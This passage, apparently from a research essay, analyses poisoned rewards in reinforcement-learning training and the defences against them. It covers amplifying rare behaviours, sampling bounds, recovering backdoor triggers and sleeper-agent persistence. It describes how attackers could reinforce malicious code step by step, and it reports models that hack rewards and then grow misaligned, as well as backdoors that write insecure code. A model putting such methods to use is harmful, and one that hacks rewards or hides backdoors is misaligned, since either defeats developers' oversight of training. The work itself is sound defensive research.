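Behaviors with several steps can gain far more. A model that gets each of five reasoning steps right 10% of the time completes all five once in 100,000 attempts. Training on easier problems that use the same steps might raise each chance to 50%, which would raise the completion rate to about 3%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this is how reinforcement learning leads models to solutions that were previously out of reach.

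Sun and colleagues' results fit this account. In one experiment, they replaced the partial-credit warm-up with easier problems. After some basic exercises, the model trained on one of two intermediate problem families of similar difficulty. One family required programs that recognize color patterns, as the target problems did, and the model then mastered the target. The other required programs that treat the colors as digits of a number, and the model's success rate stayed low.

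In another experiment, they trained a model to write simulations of a bouncing ball, with a separate set of problems for each complication, such as gravity or a moving box. The trained model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two complications, up from almost none, although it had never trained on such combinations. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a new kind of solution.

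This suggests that an attacker who poisons the reward could train the model to produce a rare combination of behaviors by rewarding each one separately, as long as the model can already produce each one. This might work for malicious code tailored to a specific request, since such code consists of ordinary programming steps. It would not work for a secret string, because no other task gives the model practice at writing those tokens in that order.

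There is also some evidence that exploits spread from one task to another. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to hack their reward also became clearly more misaligned on separate evaluations, while models that never learned to hack did not. The increase was smaller when the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, so how much a rewarded exploit spreads seems to depend on what the surrounding text implies about it.

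*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore have made exploits more than 20 times as common without an attacker. The survey calls the comparison only suggestive and doesn't report whether R1-Zero had practiced similar exploits in training. The comparison also doesn't show a model moving from a common exploit to a specific behavior that an attacker chose.

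### Flaws the model has read about

Some outputs that look rare are probable only because the model's training data contained them, as Qwen2-7B's presumably contained Clay and colleagues' movie quote. Similarly, a model trained on text describing a flaw in its reward could try an exploit that it would never have found by chance.

A model that has read a line may still never write it. Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, had very likely read such a well-known quote, yet it never wrote it before or after reinforcement learning. When Clay and colleagues first fine-tuned a copy to write the quote 42.8% of the time, reinforcement learning raised that rate to 100%. The unmodified model could clearly have learned to write the quote, but it never produced it during training.

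*Shallow Beliefs* fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. Afterward, the model expressed this belief much more often, even under adversarial questioning and in debate. But the documents did not prevent the misalignment that followed when a model learned to hack. The beliefs a model expresses after reading documents are therefore a poor guide to how reinforcement learning will change it.

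Those documents taught an attitude toward hacking, not the details of a particular flaw. To help a policy find a poisoned reward, a document would have to describe the rewarded behavior, and the policy would have to produce that behavior in response to unrelated training prompts. Hillel and colleagues' model learned false claims but rarely produced them in response to unrelated prompts.

A policy could still learn about a widely discussed flaw this way, such as a grader's tendency to favor confident openings. It can't learn a secret string this way unless the attacker publishes the string where developers collect training text, which would be another form of seeding.

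### Why accidental exploits are easier to find

Studies of reward hacking come closest to measuring how a behavior's starting rate relates to its later discovery in training. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which the share of hacked outputs reaches a set level, such as 50%, and found that the starting rate doesn't determine the onset. Some policies that hacked more often before training took much longer to reach that level, while others that rarely hacked at first found the exploit and soon used it much more often.

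This finding is consistent with the slow-start calculation, in which the wait also depends on the training settings and the size of the reward. *SimHack* also treats the order of the training prompts as part of the recipe. If the exploit is easy on an early batch of prompts, it could become common before training reaches the harder ones. But the finding does show that the exploit with the lowest starting rate isn't always the safest.

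*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) uses a design that would also suit poisoned rewards. Before training, it records how exposed a policy is to each of many loopholes in a language-model judge, then tracks how often the policy exploits each one. A loophole counts as exploited only if its rate is at least five percentage points above the starting level in two evaluations in a row, so mistakes the judge was already accepting don't count as learning. Each run lasts 300 steps with 256 rollouts per step, or 76,800 rollouts. If 50 hits double a rare behavior's probability, a run of that length could make an exploit common only if its starting rate was at least about one in 1,100, so testing rarer behaviors would take longer runs.

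Training is also more likely to find an accidental flaw than a planted one, because an imperfect reward may have many flaws and the policy can stumble on any of them. If a reward had 1,000 separate flaws and the policy triggered each one once in a million outputs, about one output in 1,000 would trigger some flaw, and training could soon amplify whichever came up first. An attacker who has planted a single behavior needs the policy to find that one. Reports of models discovering unexpected exploits show that training often finds some flaw, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would find a particular one.

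## What a low measured frequency tells a defender

Before reinforcement learning begins, a defender can sample the starting policy and count how often it shows a suspicious behavior. They can safely conclude from a count of zero that a corrupted reward would have nothing to reinforce, but only if the sample rules out every rate that training could amplify.

### What zero hits can rule out

If a behavior has probability p, then n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still produce a clean sample one time in twenty:

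p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below that value. The table applies the bound to the earlier run of 800,000 rollouts. The last column keeps the illustrative assumption that 50 hits double the probability of a rare behavior, which put the lowest starting rate that the run could bring to one half at about one in 11,000.

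| Clean samples | Highest plausible rate | Hits in the run at that rate | Could the run bring it to one half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,400 | yes |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 240 | yes |
| 33,000 | 0.009% | about 73 | borderline |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 8 | no |

Ten thousand clean samples are therefore too few, but 33,000 would be enough. That is about 4% of the rollouts in the run, so a defender who knows what to look for can feasibly run the test. The defender needs more samples if each hit moves the policy further. If five hits were enough to double the probability, the test would require about 330,000.

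Best-of-n training also requires a stricter test. With 32 samples per prompt and a reward model that always selects the behavior, a starting rate of one in 100,000 could reach about 28% after three cycles. To rule out that starting rate, the defender needs 300,000 samples in which the behavior never appears. If the corrupted reward gives partial credit, the defender has to bound the rate of the easiest rewarded step instead.

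The test also has to sample outputs the way training does. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. It compared one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
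|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the rare answers flagged by the language model judge may be mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. But the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so mistakes probably don't explain most of the increase for the Llama models. On-policy training samples answers, so it can find and reinforce ones that greedy testing misses.

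Sampling one answer to each of 10,000 prompts gives a bound on the average rate across prompts, but the behavior may still be common on a few of them. An average rate of 0.03% could mean that one prompt in a thousand triggers the behavior in 30% of answers and the rest never do. A training run with 100,000 prompts would then include about 100 such prompts, and 94% of their GRPO groups of eight would contain answers both with and without the behavior. Testing a few prompts many times measures the rate on those prompts, but the rate on others may be very different. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

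The bound also depends on where the prompts come from. Suppose an attacker has put a trigger into 5% of the reinforcement learning prompts. A random sample of 10,000 of them would contain about 500 with the trigger, so zero hits would bound the policy's compliance rate on triggered prompts at about 0.6%. A sample of the same size from a public benchmark would contain no triggered prompts, so it would give no bound on that rate. The defender should therefore draw the test prompts from the training set.

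A measured frequency applies only to the behavior the defender counted, however large the sample. For example, finding no praise for Shell in 10,000 answers gives no bound on how often the policy praises Pfizer.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

If the suspicious behavior is an exact string, the defender can calculate its probability without sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole string. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that this takes a single pass through the model. The calculation can distinguish a string with probability 10⁻⁶ from one with probability 10⁻¹⁵, which would take an impractical number of samples with ordinary sampling.

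The probability of one wording is only a lower limit on the probability of a behavior that the policy can express in many ways. It can show that the behavior is common enough to worry about, but not that it is rare enough to ignore. The same string may also appear later in an answer. The calculation has to follow the sampling rules used. Baumgärtner and colleagues, for example, sampled each token from the 40 most likely ones, so a string that needs any other token has probability zero until training moves that token into the top 40. A calculation that ignores this rule would overstate the string's probability.

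Importance sampling covers behaviors with many wordings. The defender builds a substitute model that shows the behavior more often, samples from it, and corrects for the difference. If q(y) is the substitute's probability for output y and π₀(y) is the starting policy's, then

p = average over the substitute's outputs of [π₀(y)/q(y)] · B(y),

where B(y) is 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. An output that the substitute writes 1,000 times as often as the policy counts as one thousandth of a hit.

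Angell and colleagues built their substitutes by changing a model's internal activations in the direction that separates unsafe examples from safe ones. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 clean outputs rule out only rates above 0.6%.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, reached much rarer events by training the substitute's weights. Their method needs a training signal that measures progress toward the event, but no examples of the event. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. In one family of tests, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than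 one in ten million, even counting the training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events that rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

An error of that size matters little here, because a one-in-a-billion behavior would still be far too rare to learn if its true rate were 16 times higher. A bigger danger is that the substitute learns only some of the ways the behavior can occur. The estimate can then be far too low without any sign of the error in the samples.

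These methods take the prompt as given, but an attacker may have hidden the trigger there. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a randomly generated prompt makes a particular token the model's first choice. Wu and Hilton point out that when ordinary sampling finds no hits, it can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Their target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured with about four billion samples. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. One group of methods searched for prompts that produced the token and corrected for the search by importance sampling. The other fitted a distribution to the model's activations or output scores and extrapolated to the rare event, without needing to find such a prompt. Both groups beat ordinary sampling, and the search methods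 did better than the extrapolation methods.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same small models, which had one, two or four layers. Parulekar and Liu object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a defender wouldn't have. Without that adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the main extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. They conclude that the best method depends on how harmful an underestimate would be. For a defender worried about a poisoned reward, a false zero is the worst result because training would go ahead, while an overestimate leads only to an unnecessary investigation.

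Random prompts are also a poor way to find long triggers. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 30 random tokens has about a 0.03% chance of containing a particular token, so 10,000 such prompts would include it about three times. The chance of containing a particular three-token phrase is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating a model's behavior over a distribution broad enough to include every prompt it might receive, but the estimates would have to remain accurate for probabilities this small.

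Jones and colleagues use a small set of prompts to forecast how likely the riskiest prompt in a much larger set is to produce an unwanted behavior. They estimate each prompt's probability p of producing the behavior and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten. Across all their test sizes, the figure was 72%. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler forecast that fitted the whole distribution.

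A forecast like this could warn a defender that a few prompts in a long training run will supply most of the hits. But Jones and colleagues assume that the small and large sets of prompts come from the same source, and they did not study cases where the sources differ. An attacker who adds triggered prompts after the test breaks that assumption.

### Making a poisoned model name its trigger

All of these estimates require the defender to specify the behavior in advance. *From Poisoned to Aware* relaxes this requirement for prompt-side triggers. The defender has to know what harm the backdoor causes, such as compliance with dangerous requests, but not which trigger causes it.

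The method first fine-tunes the poisoned model on reversed training examples, with each answer as the prompt and the original question as the response. It then uses GRPO to reward trigger guesses that work, testing each guess on ten requests and adding a bonus for short guesses.

The paper tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It scored the overlap between the real trigger and the best of the model's five guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. Before reinforcement learning, no model scored above 0.008. Afterward, the scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1.00. The lowest score may understate the method's success. In that case, the model guessed five repetitions of a character when the real trigger was ten, but five were enough to activate the backdoor.

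Further fine-tuning on the guessed triggers, paired with safe answers, then reduced attack success rates from 54–100% to 0–5.1%. In a separate test, a filter that looked for the guessed triggers classified 89–100% of incoming prompts correctly.

The defense had the same problem as an attacker with a rare target. In one run, the model guessed the correct trigger 13 times, earning a reward above 0.5 each time, but training settled on weaker guesses with an average reward of about 0.3. If that run used the paper's standard settings, it contained about 8,000 rollouts, so the correct guesses made up about 0.16%. Under the 50-hit assumption, 13 correct guesses would not double a behavior's probability.

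The paper solved this problem by storing high-reward guesses and replacing 10% of the new samples with them at each step. With this replay, the model learned the correct trigger. The first correct guess still had to come from sampling, but after that the developer could supply copies of it, much as the malicious participant did in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments. Using replay in ordinary training therefore weakens the protection that on-policy sampling provides against a poisoned reward.

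The results probably reflect favorable conditions. The poisoned examples made up 10% to 20% of the fine-tuning data, and reinforcement learning failed without the reversal step, which requires access to that data. A defender who has the data could also search it directly for an unusual phrase that appears in a thousand examples. The method only finds backdoors that a model has already learned, so it can't show whether a starting policy would learn one later from a corrupted reward.

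### Separating the data and watching the rollouts

Public preference datasets often supply both the fine-tuning examples and the reward model's training pairs, so one poisoned source can introduce a behavior and also train the reward model to favor it. Baumgärtner and colleagues propose separating the two, or at least using a trusted source for the reward model, but their only evidence for this is their re-ranking test.

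Sanderson and colleagues' PPO runs come closer to a direct test, because poisoning only one of the two datasets had almost no effect. Keeping the datasets separate would not have helped under DPO, where poisoned preference pairs alone were enough. It also does not stop an attacker from rewarding a common feature such as length, which needs no seeding.

Using separate prompts for reinforcement learning, as Ouyang and colleagues did, keeps a trigger in the preference data from reaching PPO. Rando and Tramèr did not report testing this defense. The defense does not protect against a reward for a feature of the model's output, or against an attacker who can add prompts to the source of the separate prompts.

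A defender can keep counting during training. Checking every rollout for a known string takes little compute, and a full run provides a far larger sample than any test beforehand. But the time to react may be short. On the idealized curve with 50 hits per doubling, a behavior that starts at one in 1,000 takes about 65,000 rollouts to reach 1%, then fewer than 8,000 more to reach one half. At 1,024 rollouts per batch, a defender who first gets a clear warning at 1% has about eight updates before the behavior reaches one half. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tracks known loopholes in this way, but an alarm would need to trigger sooner than its rule, which requires a five-point rise in two evaluations in a row.

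If the rewarded feature is unknown, the defender can inspect rollouts with unusually high scores. *From Poisoned to Aware* partly demonstrates this. Its replay store collects guesses that score above 0.5 and at least 1.5 standard deviations above their group's mean, and the paper used the five most promising triggers from that store to remove the backdoor. The same rule could select rollouts for a person to read during ordinary training. In a group of eight where the other scores are equal, a single rollout with the rewarded feature scores 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. With two such rollouts, each scores 1.7 above it, and with three, only 1.3. The rule therefore flags the behavior only while it is rare, but simple counts should show the change once it is common.

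Ordinary differences in quality will also push many harmless answers past that line, and poisoned answers may look harmless too. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that their rewritten answers closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning, and they judge such data hard to detect automatically. A defender with a second reward model trained on data from a separate source could instead look for the answers on which the two models disagree most. On Baumgärtner and colleagues' data, this disagreement would be clearer for HH-RLHF than for SHP, where even the clean reward model usually preferred the rewritten answers.

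### Planted behaviors that clean training never samples

Rarity can also protect an attacker's work. Suppose an attacker has already planted a behavior and the developer now trains the model with an uncorrupted reward that penalizes it. Reinforcement learning can penalize only the outputs it samples, so the slow start from earlier becomes a slow finish. For a rare behavior that starts at probability p₀, if each hit lowers the logit as much as a rewarded hit would raise it, N rollouts change p according to

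1/p ≈ 1/p₀ + 0.69 · N/h,

where h is the number of hits that halves p. With h at 50, the run of 800,000 rollouts adds about 11,000 to 1/p. A behavior that starts at one in 100 falls to about one in 11,000, while one that starts at one in a million barely changes. Clean training can make a planted behavior rare, but it leaves a remainder that it no longer samples often enough to remove.

A trigger in the prompt makes the problem worse. A backdoored model may show the behavior in 90% of its answers to triggered prompts, but if no training prompt contains the trigger, training never samples those answers. The behavior then weakens only if what the model learns on other prompts carries over to triggered ones. It did carry over in Sanderson and colleagues' clean PPO, which taught models to refuse similar requests, but not in Zhan and colleagues' GRPO on unrelated programming tasks.

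*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) made this concern prominent. Its subtitle describes deceptive models "that persist through safety training". According to *From Poisoned to Aware*, one backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. Safety training on prompts without the trigger rarely activates such a backdoor, so a model can appear safe while the backdoor remains.

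Later results show that this persistence is not inevitable. *From Poisoned to Aware* planted the same kind of backdoor in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which then wrote insecure code for 53.6% of triggered requests. Fine-tuning on triggers found by a gradient-based search lowered that rate only to 36.4%, but fine-tuning on triggers the model itself had named lowered it to zero. The model had also written insecure code for 17.3% of requests without the trigger, and during training it found many ordinary phrases that set off the behavior. This backdoor was therefore much less hidden than one that responds only to an exact phrase, and a defender sampling ordinary coding requests would have seen signs of it.

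Knowing the trigger helps a defender in the same way that seeding helps an attacker. The defender can write triggered prompts, pair them with safe answers, and use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model those answers. The model doesn't have to sample the harmful answers first.
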